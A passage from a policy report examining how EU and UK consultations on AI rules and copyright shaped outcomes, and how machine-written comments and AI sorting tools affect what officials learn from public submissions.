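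Everyone else mostly took part in large online meetings. According to the investigation, participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions beforehand through an app, others voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. This seems to conflict with the European Commission's statement that participants could comment during each meeting. Voting is a poor way to find new information, since a fact only one person knows will rarely win many votes.

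Civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, and got their own workshop only after the third draft. One source said they felt "drowned out". Such burdens can lead to information capture. One group, Reporters Without Borders, left, but its departure looks more like a protest than a result of exhaustion, because it had complained that the code neglected threats to reliable information. Other groups stayed for fear that the code would get weaker without them.

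### The charge of privileged access

The Commission does not dispute that the workshops took place. It says on its website that developers are the code's "main addressees" and that the workshops helped inform each round of drafting. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act itself gives developers the leading role and other groups a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

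Google, on the other side, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the model developers. This was true of the working groups as a whole, but the developers also had their own meetings with the people writing the text, so the number of participants is a poor measure of influence.

Confidentiality was a good reason to hold such meetings, but it does not explain why the other participants could not see a summary with the trade secrets removed. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the chairs heard about failed safety tests or mostly listened to objections.

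Three commitments show how the text moved. The entries for the second and third drafts follow the investigation's account.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not one of the four named risks, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for others |
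| Datasets obtained from other parties | Check them for copyright problems | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate commitment |
| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output | Technical safeguards, and a prohibition in the terms of use |

The change on discrimination is the clearest case of a draft matching what lobbyists requested. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The identical wording suggests that the two rivals coordinated, so the chairs should have treated their requests as one argument.

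That argument was mainly legal. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, and small, simple models can discriminate too. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, argued in a joint letter with other groups that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks, even those that someone else must also assess. The chairs could weigh both readings without any private data from the companies. They may have found the companies' reading more convincing, but that judgement about the law would not show that they had learned anything new about how models discriminate.

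The chairs defended their choice of risks in a published explainer. CDT's footnotes show that the explainer cited safety frameworks AI companies had written for themselves, including Anthropic's. Such frameworks are a sensible place to look for risks like loss of control over a model, which companies have studied more than most governments have. They are a less reliable guide to what a law on fundamental rights should cover. A company chooses which dangers to include, so a regulator who starts from its list may leave out the same dangers the company did.

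The copyright commitments became weaker in some respects and stronger in others. Companies objected that a commitment to check other people's datasets would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft weakened that commitment, and the final code does not include it as a separate one. But the final code again prohibits infringing uses, which is hard to explain by the companies' influence. Authors' groups, campaigners and members of Parliament had all objected to the third draft, and Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, describe the code as the subject of heated discussions.

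Officials may also have made the concessions because they needed companies to sign the code, which would be useless without signatures. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. The US government also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. A civil society representative told the investigators that officials did not want to give companies everything, but "enough to get them to sign". If so, pressure would have changed the code without officials learning anything, as in the earlier example of a threatened lawsuit.

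Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* says that the final version came closer than the first to supporting Europe's economic goals, though the company still worried about delays to AI in Europe. By early 2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had asked for concessions but refused to sign even the weaker text.

The charge of unequal access is well supported, and it is plausible that this access changed how the code treats discrimination and third-party datasets. The investigation does not show that the workshops made the difference, because the companies also sent papers to national governments and met the Commission privately. In late June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received another round of special access just before the process ended,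 after the formal drafting rounds had closed.

Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that two groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. Wavestone, which led the consortium of consultants, had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France. CEPS, which was also in the consortium, received membership fees from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

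The consultants reportedly summarised written comments for the drafters, so a bias could have affected what the chairs read. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. In its analysis of the AI definition, CEPS openly criticised the over-representation of industry, which is slight evidence that it did not hide unwelcome facts. Independent readers could test the summaries by comparing them with a sample of the original comments and noting anything the consultants left out.

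A member of Parliament has made a different complaint to the Ombudsman. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy they use to build their models, but the code appears to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If the complaint is right, the drafting process produced a code that conflicts with the law it was meant to explain, despite comments from hundreds of organisations.

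### The digital omnibus and the Commission's record

In 2019 the European Court of Auditors reviewed 26 of the European Commission's public consultations. In its report, *Have your say!*, the court rated the Commission's framework for consultation highly but was more critical of how the Commission used it. The court wanted the Commission to do more to reach people who would not otherwise take part, and to tell participants sooner what had come of their replies.

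The late publication of the analysis on the AI definition suggests that feedback is still slow. The framework has also weakened since the audit. Even before the Commission relaxed its rules in April 2026, it had begun to skip some of the usual steps for laws it presented as simplification.

One of these was the digital omnibus, a package of changes to laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. The Commission held a four-week call for evidence in September and October 2025 and published its proposals on 19 November, about five weeks after the call closed. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the limited public consultation and the lack of an impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. The Commission argued that the changes were too technical to need an impact assessment.

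The Commission published a paper estimating savings instead of an impact assessment. One proposed change would have removed the need to register in a public database for companies that judged their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission expected this to save 100 euros per company, or 148,500 euros a year in total. As with the US request about rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, officials had a figure for the burden but not for the benefit, which in this case was that regulators and the public could see who had claimed the exemption.

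The most important change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which the Act had set to begin in August 2026. Industry had widely demanded a delay and wanted a longer one than it got. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the package with the positions of large technology companies to show how much influence they had.

The delay had another cause, however. The rules depend on technical standards that explain how to comply, and the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Companies asking for a delay were right that most of the standards did not exist, and by October 2026 the bodies had still published only one. But the Commission had ordered the standards itself and didn't need a consultation to find out that they were late.

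Parliament and the Council have since adopted the AI part of the omnibus. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May 2026, while Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts Parliament's vote in June. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only given itself more time. Negotiations on the other part, which covers data and privacy, had not begun by the end of March 2026.

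From December 2026, the final text also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The Delors Centre's outline of the Commission's original proposal includes no such ban. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups protested that the third draft of the code had made measures against such images voluntary. The public outcry in early 2026 over sexualised pictures made with the chatbot Grok is a likelier cause of the ban than their letter, but the groups had identified a serious problem more than a year before the text was adopted.

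The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) concerns three sets of proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had called them urgent and skipped impact assessments and public consultations. The Ombudsman found that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. For the sustainability proposal, the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment, so even its internal experts had little chance to correct mistakes. No Ombudsman finding covers how the Commission prepared the digital omnibus.

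The decision is still relevant to AI because the digital omnibus also went ahead without an impact assessment, though the Commission gave a different reason for skipping it. When the Ombudsman closed the three cases in June 2026, she was not satisfied that the Commission would fix the problem. The Commission had listed "political context", a term that could cover almost anything, among the grounds for urgency. In February 2026 it had promised that the papers replacing impact assessments would summarise what stakeholders said, but it left that promise out of the new rules it announced in April.

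The Ombudsman also doubted that a call for evidence is enough for an urgent proposal, because people answer it before the Commission has worked out its options. At that stage they cannot point out that a particular clause won't work, as readers of NIST's first draft on misuse could.

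## UK AI consultations traced from question to result

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Ministers have consulted several times on rules for AI and have mostly decided to wait, so researchers seldom have a final law to compare with the proposal. But the government publishes responses to its consultations, and for the largest one, on copyright, Parliament required it to explain itself in detail.

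### The 2023 white paper on regulation

In March 2023 the government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, apply five principles to AI in their own fields. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. Ministers planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. A 12-week consultation on the white paper drew 409 written responses, according to Freshfields' *UK staying the course on pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and officials also held roundtables, technical workshops and one-to-one meetings.

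The UK government published its response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in February 2024. Ministers had meant to reply the previous autumn, according to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's response to 2023 White Paper on AI regulation* (2024). The government kept the framework and all five principles. In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Sanchez-Graells found "very little movement" from the original proposals.

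The main change was that the government now accepted that AI would eventually need legislation, and it discussed binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. Some respondents may have persuaded it, but in November 2023, after the consultation had closed, the UK also hosted an international AI Safety Summit and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests models itself. According to AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government built the summit's achievements into its response. Comparing the white paper with the government's response therefore can't show whether the consultation responses or the summit changed ministers' minds.

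The change has had little practical effect so far. In September 2026 the minister for AI told a House of Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In November the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which lists gaps including the lack of legal powers to access models and the need for mandatory incident reporting.

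### Four options for copyright

Developers usually copy large numbers of books, pictures and songs to train AI models. Copying these works in the UK generally requires permission unless an exception applies, such as the one for non-commercial research. According to the lawyers Berry and Huang, the government's attempts at reform began with a consultation in 2020. In 2022 ministers announced a broad exception for data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material, including AI training. They dropped the plan in 2023 after the creative industries objected, so officials knew about the main objection well before they consulted again.

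The new consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options, and the government said it preferred option 3, which resembled existing EU law. The first set of figures below comes from the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), and the second from its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | Support in online replies | Support in online and emailed replies |
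|---|---|---|
| 0: Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1: Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: Allow data mining of any work the developer can lawfully access | 0.5% | Lowest of the four (no figure) |
| 3: Allow data mining unless the owner opts out, with more disclosure by developers | 3% | 3% |

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. Support for option 1 fell by seven percentage points between the two documents because officials had added the emails. If both figures are shares of all the replies counted, about three in ten emails chose option 1, and about as many chose option 0. Many supporters of option 1 were happy with copyright law itself and mainly wanted help enforcing it, so the difference matters less than it seems. With or without the emails, more than nine in ten respondents opposed a new exception.

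The creative industries objected to the principle as well as the practical details. UK Music, which represents the music industry, wrote that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". The Society of Authors said the consultation itself was creating uncertainty and harming the market for licences.

AI developers were less united. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured option 2 because it would give them legal certainty. Google supported a modified version of option 3. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, also wanted option 2, and argued that the alternatives would widen the gap between start-ups and the "tech giants".

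### Why the count is not a poll

After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response. About 80 officials read them without using AI tools such as Consult, the government's software for sorting replies. They recorded the themes in each response and whether the writer was for or against a proposal. More than 3,000 replies, just under a third according to the government, were based on templates that organisations had circulated.

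Pollsters choose whom to ask, ideally at random, so that the answers reflect the views of the whole population, but people decide for themselves whether to reply to a consultation. Suppose 50,000 illustrators strongly oppose a change and one in ten writes in. Five million office workers who use AI tools mildly favour it, but only one in 50,000 writes in. Officials would receive 5,000 letters against and 100 in favour, so 98 percent of the replies would oppose a change that 99 percent of the people affected support. The true figures for copyright could be very different, and the public might well agree with the illustrators, but we can't find out by counting replies.

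The government acknowledged that the distribution of preferences partly reflected the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 2 or option 3, so the low support for those options mainly reflects how few replies came from that sector. The government also warned that the AI users who replied might not represent all the sectors that use AI.

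One widely used template argued that an opt-out would hurt small creators most because they were the least likely to use it. The argument is serious, but as with the US letter-writing campaigns, officials mainly learned from the copies how many people cared, not how many small creators would fail to opt out.

### What officials could learn about opting out

The replies were more informative about whether opt-outs would work. Under option 3, owners of works available online would have to reserve their rights in a machine-readable form. Respondents described problems with each of the several ways to do this.

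Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. Many do, and Google and Meta supported this method. But crawlers can ignore the file, and an illustrator can't add one to somebody else's website. The News Media Association, which represents publishers, said some AI developers disguised their crawlers as human readers.

The owner can instead put an instruction in the metadata of the picture or song. The Association of Photographers replied that metadata "is not robust, cannot be locked", and that platforms often remove it from uploaded files. A central register of opt-outs would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to build it and developers would have to use it.

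Officials could check the photographers' claim about metadata themselves by uploading a labelled photograph to a few popular platforms, downloading it again and seeing whether the label was still there. That makes the claim much more useful than a prediction of how much money photographers would lose.

Other respondents found gaps in the proposal. Some asked what would happen if one co-author of a work opted out and another didn't. Alina Trapova, an academic at University College London, asked whether an opt-out could take effect after a developer had already copied the work. OpenAI worried that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run, then remove the opted-out works and retrain. Like the commenters on the US guidance on misuse, these respondents could find faults because they had a specific proposal to examine.

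Many creators and several large AI developers predicted that option 3 would fail, but for opposite reasons. The creators thought opting out would be so difficult that few would manage it, so they would lose control of their work and developers could use most of it without paying. The developers thought opting out could be made so easy that the exception would give them little access. The government concluded that it could not forecast the effects because nobody knew how many works owners would withdraw.

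Both predictions suited the groups that made them, since most creators wanted no exception and these developers wanted one without an opt-out. Officials had good reason to give more weight to the specific faults respondents identified than to either prediction.

### The missing economic evidence

The economic evidence was weaker. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option. It also named no preferred option, although the government had preferred option 3 in December 2024.

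A central argument for a copyright exception was that it would bring AI training to the UK. Large AI firms told the government that they trained their main models abroad, usually in the US, and officials knew of no frontier model being trained in a UK data centre. Copyright law could explain this, but so could energy costs and a shortage of computing power, in which case changing the law might achieve little. Even the Startup Coalition said that developers would still train models on British material elsewhere, whether or not its owners had opted out.

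Surveys can measure how common a problem is better than the consultation could. In an Office for National Statistics survey, about 1 percent of businesses said that legal risks related to copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI. Research commissioned by Microsoft and carried out by Public First found that 39 percent of firms already using data mining saw legal risks as a barrier to using more AI. Both figures may be right, because the first covers businesses in general, most of which don't mine data, while the second covers only firms that do and includes legal risks other than copyright.

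Officials also lacked good information about the market for licences. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39 percent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The government's assessment cites research that found about 14 major deals in 2024 involving content companies with UK-based parents. The only buyers were four American companies. Buyers and sellers rarely publish the full terms of their deals. Officials would probably have learned more about the value of training data by requesting those contracts in confidence than by collecting thousands more opinions. The government has since commissioned research on how creative businesses deal with AI licensing.

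### Learning or political pressure?

By December 2025 the government was saying that option 3 "was framed as the preferred one" in the consultation. On 18 March 2026 it formally dropped that preference. It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' approaches. It did not cite a finding that option 3's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

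Political pressure is an obvious explanation. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, recalled in ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that critics included Elton John and Paul McCartney. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for copyright owners to a data bill. The two houses eventually agreed on a duty to publish the report and the economic assessment, according to Wiggin's *AI and copyright*. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the government's December statement as a sign that a "well-coordinated campaign" by owners of creative work had succeeded.

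The government could also have discovered many of the problems without another consultation. The EU had adopted an opt-out similar to option 3 in 2019, and ministers had already abandoned one copyright exception after protests. They had said in advance that they would proceed with option 3 only if they were confident it would work.

But officials did not adopt option 1, even though it had 81 percent support. They decided against applying UK copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because companies might delay those models in the UK or withdraw them. Technology companies had raised this risk, although they sent far fewer letters. Over 90 percent of those who answered a question on disclosure wanted developers to reveal the sources of their training material. The government offered to develop best practice and left open whether to consider a legal duty later.

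Officials also considered an idea that was not among the four options. Several academics, libraries and life-science companies suggested a narrower exception, for example for scientific research, that would not let developers produce competing songs or pictures. The government analysed this at some length and promised to gather more evidence. This is a good sign that officials weighed arguments as well as counting replies, though the proposal has not yet led to a change in the law.

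A political stalemate would have produced much the same result. Creators could make option 3 too politically difficult for ministers, and AI companies could make option 1 look dangerous to the economy, which left the existing law in place. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, avoided choosing between the two groups in the UK Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025). She said the government's approach had to support "prosperity for all UK citizens" and growth across the economy, including the creative industries.

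Pressure and learning most likely both played a part. The protests made option 3 politically difficult to defend, and the evidence on opt-outs weakened the case for it. Pressure probably mattered more to the decision to drop it, because ministers had retreated from a similar plan in 2023 without this evidence. Internal papers could test this by showing whether officials began to doubt the technology before or after ministers began to worry about the votes in the Lords.

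### Results in 2026

The clearest proposal to change the law that came out of the consultation concerns a smaller question, the copyright protection that the UK has given since 1988 to works a computer generates without a human author. Most people who answered this question wanted to end that protection for works made solely by AI. In March 2026 the government proposed to remove it "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while keeping protection for works that people make with AI's help.

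The absence of evidence is fairly informative here, because a company that relied on the protection had every reason to say so and could have supported its claim with a contract or an investment decision. It is more informative than a developer's silence about a failed safety test, although some of the businesses that benefit may not have known about the consultation.

Progress on other subjects has been slow. The government promised to explore new rights over digital replicas of people and planned a consultation for summer 2026. In a letter dated 13 October, Dinenage asked when it would begin and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). On 30 November performers were still asking for such rights. Their union, Equity, said more than 5,000 of its members had signed a letter seeking them (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet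 sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026).

Creators are also waiting for better information about training data. Phelan petitioned Parliament for a legal duty of disclosure in *Protect creators' rights*, and the government replied in August that it would look at best practice as part of a wider review. The government is also waiting for the courts. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, has appealed after failing to persuade the High Court that the AI company Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns in its title that the appeal will leave some questions open.

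### Five narrow questions about personal data

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, issued five calls for evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, between January and September 2024. Each call dealt with one legal problem and set out the ICO's provisional view for people to respond to. The ICO received more than 200 responses in total and published its conclusions in December 2024.

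| Question | What the ICO did with its provisional position |
|---|---|
| When may developers collect personal data from the web for training? | Changed it |
| How specific must they be about the purpose of using the data? | Kept it |
| How accurate must training data and outputs be? | Kept it |
| How can people exercise their rights over data used in a model? | Changed it |
| Which company in the supply chain is legally responsible? | Kept it |

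The change on web data is one of the clearest examples of learning in any of these consultations. In its first call, the ICO said it understood that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data from large-scale scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. Respondents supplied evidence of other methods, such as some publishers collecting personal data directly from people and licensing it openly. The ICO still accepted that developers might have a "legitimate interest" in scraping, which can make it lawful, but it now expected them to show why they couldn't use another source.

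The ICO had written down its view, received evidence that challenged it, and changed its analysis. Publishers had an interest in promoting licences because they sell them, but the ICO could check for itself that licensed data existed. It is much harder to establish whether there is enough of this data to train a large model, and the ICO said it would keep discussing this with developers and researchers.

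Developers can sometimes avoid certain duties related to people's rights, such as giving people a copy of their data, if they cannot identify those people. The ICO clarified that developers who rely on this rule must demonstrate that they can't identify anyone. They must also let people supply extra information that would make identification possible. This change makes clear what developers have to prove, but it is weaker evidence that the ICO learned something new about how models store personal data.

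The ICO's calls differed from one another, so they don't support asking the same question every year. They also don't prove that narrow questions alone made the difference. The ICO was interpreting an existing law, while ministers were deciding whether to change one that affected the income of two large industries. Ministers would have faced a fierce campaign even if they had split their copyright consultation into five parts. But a separate call on opt-outs, with a published estimate of how many copyright owners would use them, would have given respondents a specific figure to correct.

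## Machine-written submissions and machine reading of them

About 80 officials read the replies to the UK's copyright consultation themselves. Some other agencies now use software for part of that work, and the way it sorts submissions affects which points officials see. Chatbots also make it easy to send thousands of differently worded letters, and these machine-written letters change what officials can infer from the submissions.

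### When a letter costs almost nothing to write

Officials used to be able to infer from the effort of writing a letter that the writer cared about the issue. In the earlier example, a short letter took an hour, worth about 20 dollars, so anyone who wrote one presumably cared at least that much. Officials could infer at least 200,000 dollars' worth of concern from 10,000 letters. With a chatbot, the same letter might take a minute, worth about 33 cents, and 10,000 letters might represent only about 3,300 dollars' worth. People who care a great deal still write, but officials can't tell them apart from people who barely care.

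For US rules, this loss is smaller than it seems, because mass campaigns had already made letters easy to produce and agencies don't count them as votes. But officials can easily recognise and group copies of a form letter, whereas a chatbot can word every letter differently and invent a different life story for each.

The invented stories are the bigger threat to learning, because a false account of personal experience now takes almost no effort to produce but still takes as long to check.

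AI tools could also partly correct the imbalance in who takes part in consultations. A nurse who knows why a sepsis warning fails at night can have a chatbot turn rough notes into a clear comment, and a charity with one analyst can use AI to search a company's 2,000 pages in an afternoon.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 44 US agencies and asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched real comments. The models criticised rules in general terms, cited few sources and offered little that resembled personal experience. Most models agreed more with government commenters (up to 68 percent of their claims) than with labour unions (as little as 26 percent). The points that no person raised may still be good ones, but an agency that consulted a model instead of the public would miss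 much of what workers have to say.

### From a 2019 test to recent campaigns

Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes an early test from October 2019, when Idaho wanted to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on comments about similar plans in other states. Weiss read about 2,000 generated comments and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A program then submitted them to the federal Medicaid website over four days.

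The generated comments made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 in the docket. The website seems to have blocked the program's internet address after 897 of them, but the program kept submitting from addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. In one generated comment, the supposed writer claimed to have been a social worker for over 35 years.

Weiss also recruited people online to tell the generated comments from the others. The 108 who passed a screening test with obvious examples each judged 20 comments. On average, they got 49.6 percent right, no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew the generated comments.

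Weiss deliberately made the test hard by removing the incoherent comments and using only short ones. The judges were paid online workers, who might miss mistakes that a Medicaid official would notice. But GPT-2 is primitive by today's standards, and current models write coherently without that filtering. Officials should not expect to spot machine-written letters by reading them.

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) said the chatbot was unlikely to cause new problems for federal commenting, given the existing safeguards. That was a reasonable view for agencies that weigh the arguments in comments and ignore the number of comments, but it is less reassuring for bodies whose members worry about public opinion.

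In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution regulator voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments generated by CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" campaign platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the regulator's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the comments. Canary Media reports that environmental and health advocates want officials to investigate.

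The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. It isn't clear how the company used AI, and we can't tell from five replies how many of the 20,000 comments were false. The board also had other reasons to back down, since a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Agency insiders still thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. If they did, it was because there were so many of them, and there is no sign that the board learned anything about air pollution from them. The regulator had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

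A campaign on a federal rule in July 2026 left clearer traces. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had proposed requiring transgender people to state their sex assigned at birth when buying a gun. On 20 July, 5.1 percent of comments supported the rule, but within 72 hours 54 percent did. Assigned Media's *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* found that 2,072 comments, 96 percent of the supportive ones, fitted a single template with interchangeable phrases.

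After the first few comments, each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times. People would have favoured some phrases over others, and even random choice would have produced more variation, typically a dozen or so either side of the average. A program therefore probably worked through the phrases in turn. This does not prove fraud, because real people could have used a generator that a campaign group sent them.

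Assigned Media needed only 60 lines of code to find these comments because whoever sent them used a crude method that predates chatbots. A campaign using a current language model would probably not leave such a regular pattern. Because investigators mostly catch the crude campaigns, documented cases are a poor guide to how common machine-written comments are.

Rising totals don't show whether AI is writing more submissions either. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that Regulations.gov, the US government's main comment website, averaged about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year in 2000–2007, 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The first increase came long before ChatGPT, and a few very large dockets drive the totals.

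Until September 2026, a sender could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without writing extra letters. The site asked how many people an attached file represented and added whatever number the sender typed to the displayed count. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes an experiment in which one submission raised a docket's count from 310 to over a million. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that journalists had cited 500,000 comments on a White House rule about federal grants, when the true number was a little over 164,000.

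In October 2026 an adviser at the Department of Transportation said that agencies used to get perhaps 10 responses to a request and now get 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot". According to Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, the remark was about market research and bids for government contracts. Agencies use the name "request for information" for both this market research and policy consultations, but a company that hopes for a contract has a reason to respond that few people have in a policy consultation. The figure is also one official's rough estimate.

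### How software sorts submissions

Sorting software usually extracts the separate points from each submission, groups similar points under topics and records which submissions raised each topic. People then check a sample. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in unusual detail in *Traceable by Design*. They tried it on 4,322 responses to the European Commission's 2025 call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law covering manipulative design and similar practices.

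Most of the responses were short texts typed into a web form, and the language model received these in full. Longer PDF files were first converted to plain text. A program then split them into paragraphs and scored each one, raising the score for length and the share of letters and lowering it for digits. The program left out low-scoring paragraphs unless it needed them for minimum coverage of a document.

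The model, GPT-5 nano, received one paragraph at a time with a list of seven topics. It had to name the paragraph's topics and copy out a supporting quotation for each. If none of the seven fitted, it could propose a new one. Because it processed each paragraph separately, it proposed 1,458 new labels, including "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Further software and a manual review of rare labels reduced these to 224.

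About 11 percent of the extracted items fell outside the seven topics and concerned matters such as age verification, digital ownership and censorship by payment companies. A fixed list of topics would have missed them, much as the EU's early focus on applications left no category for general-purpose models.

Of the model's 20,951 quotations, 99.1 percent matched the source text, so it rarely invented quotations. This match rate doesn't measure whether the model found every important point or chose the right topics. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of topic quality to future work.

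They think the most serious errors occur before the text reaches the model, for example when software reads straight across a two-column page. Their scoring rule also gives zero to any paragraph whose characters are less than 35 percent letters. In a long submission, a table of malfunction times could easily score zero, so the most informative page might never reach the model. The system records what it skipped, so officials can check.

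The UK's copyright consultation would be a demanding test of Consult, the government's sorting tool, because officials have already recorded the themes in the replies by hand. A fair test would also measure how often two officials disagree about the same reply, since nobody should expect the software to agree with officials more often than officials agree with each other.

### How a 95 percent accurate summary can miss the point

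Suppose the agency that proposed a 24-hour deadline for reporting malfunctions in medical AI receives 2,000 comments, and software sorts each one by its main point. All the numbers here are invented:

| Main point of the comment | Comments | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline is too short | 900 | 880 |
| The deadline is too long | 600 | 580 |
| Reporting costs too much | 300 | 280 |
| Reports could expose patients' data | 180 | 160 |
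| Something else | 20 | 0 |
| All comments | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) |

The software misclassifies all 20 unusual comments because it puts each under the common topic it most resembles. In one, a hospital engineer explains that when the laboratory's data feed breaks, the sepsis system keeps displaying the last score it calculated. Nobody notices, and the log records normal operation, so the reporting deadline would never start to run, whether it was 24 hours or 72. Because the engineer mentions the deadline several times, the software files the letter under the topic "too short", and the summary omits the point.

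Checking 100 comments at random would probably not reveal the problem, because the sample has only a one in 20 chance of including the engineer's letter. Officials would find about five errors and reasonably conclude that the software was 95 percent accurate. They would do better to look for unusual comments, starting with those that fit their topic least well. They could also read everything, which would take 100 hours at three minutes per comment.

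Real systems show similar gaps between overall accuracy and accuracy in particular cases. When Spangher and colleagues checked 50 labels from each of 11 steps in their analysis, 95 percent were correct. But a component that decided whether two passages matched scored between 0.73 and 0.81 out of 1 at four agencies and below 0.1 at six others, including the FDA. The low scores are very uncertain because each is based on between one and 25 true matches. A stronger model then checked the more likely matches, but it could not recover any that the component had ruled out.

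Even before that, only about 71 percent of the collected comments yielded usable text, and for NIST only 43 percent did. An agency should do better with its own files, but it should still report how many its software could not read.

A few comments may matter more than thousands of others. The education site On EdTech examined 8,719 comments on a US education rule and expected four legal filings to matter far more than some 6,000 other comments combined. But those filings would matter mainly in court. Agencies in Shapiro's study rejected most objections to their legal authority, so the filings may influence the rule without teaching officials much about education.

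Summaries also tend to leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions and found that the order of the opinions biased the summaries and that the summaries gave minority positions too little coverage. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias came mainly from omitting speakers, not from misrepresenting them. Omissions are harder to catch than false quotations, because an official can look up a quotation but may not know that the summary left out a letter.

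Models can also change the meaning of comments in ways that are hard to catch. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes a 2023 attempt to summarise comments to NTIA, in which models often introduced subtle but significant changes. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agency should test its current tool rather than rely on old error rates.

### What US agencies do, and the legal objections

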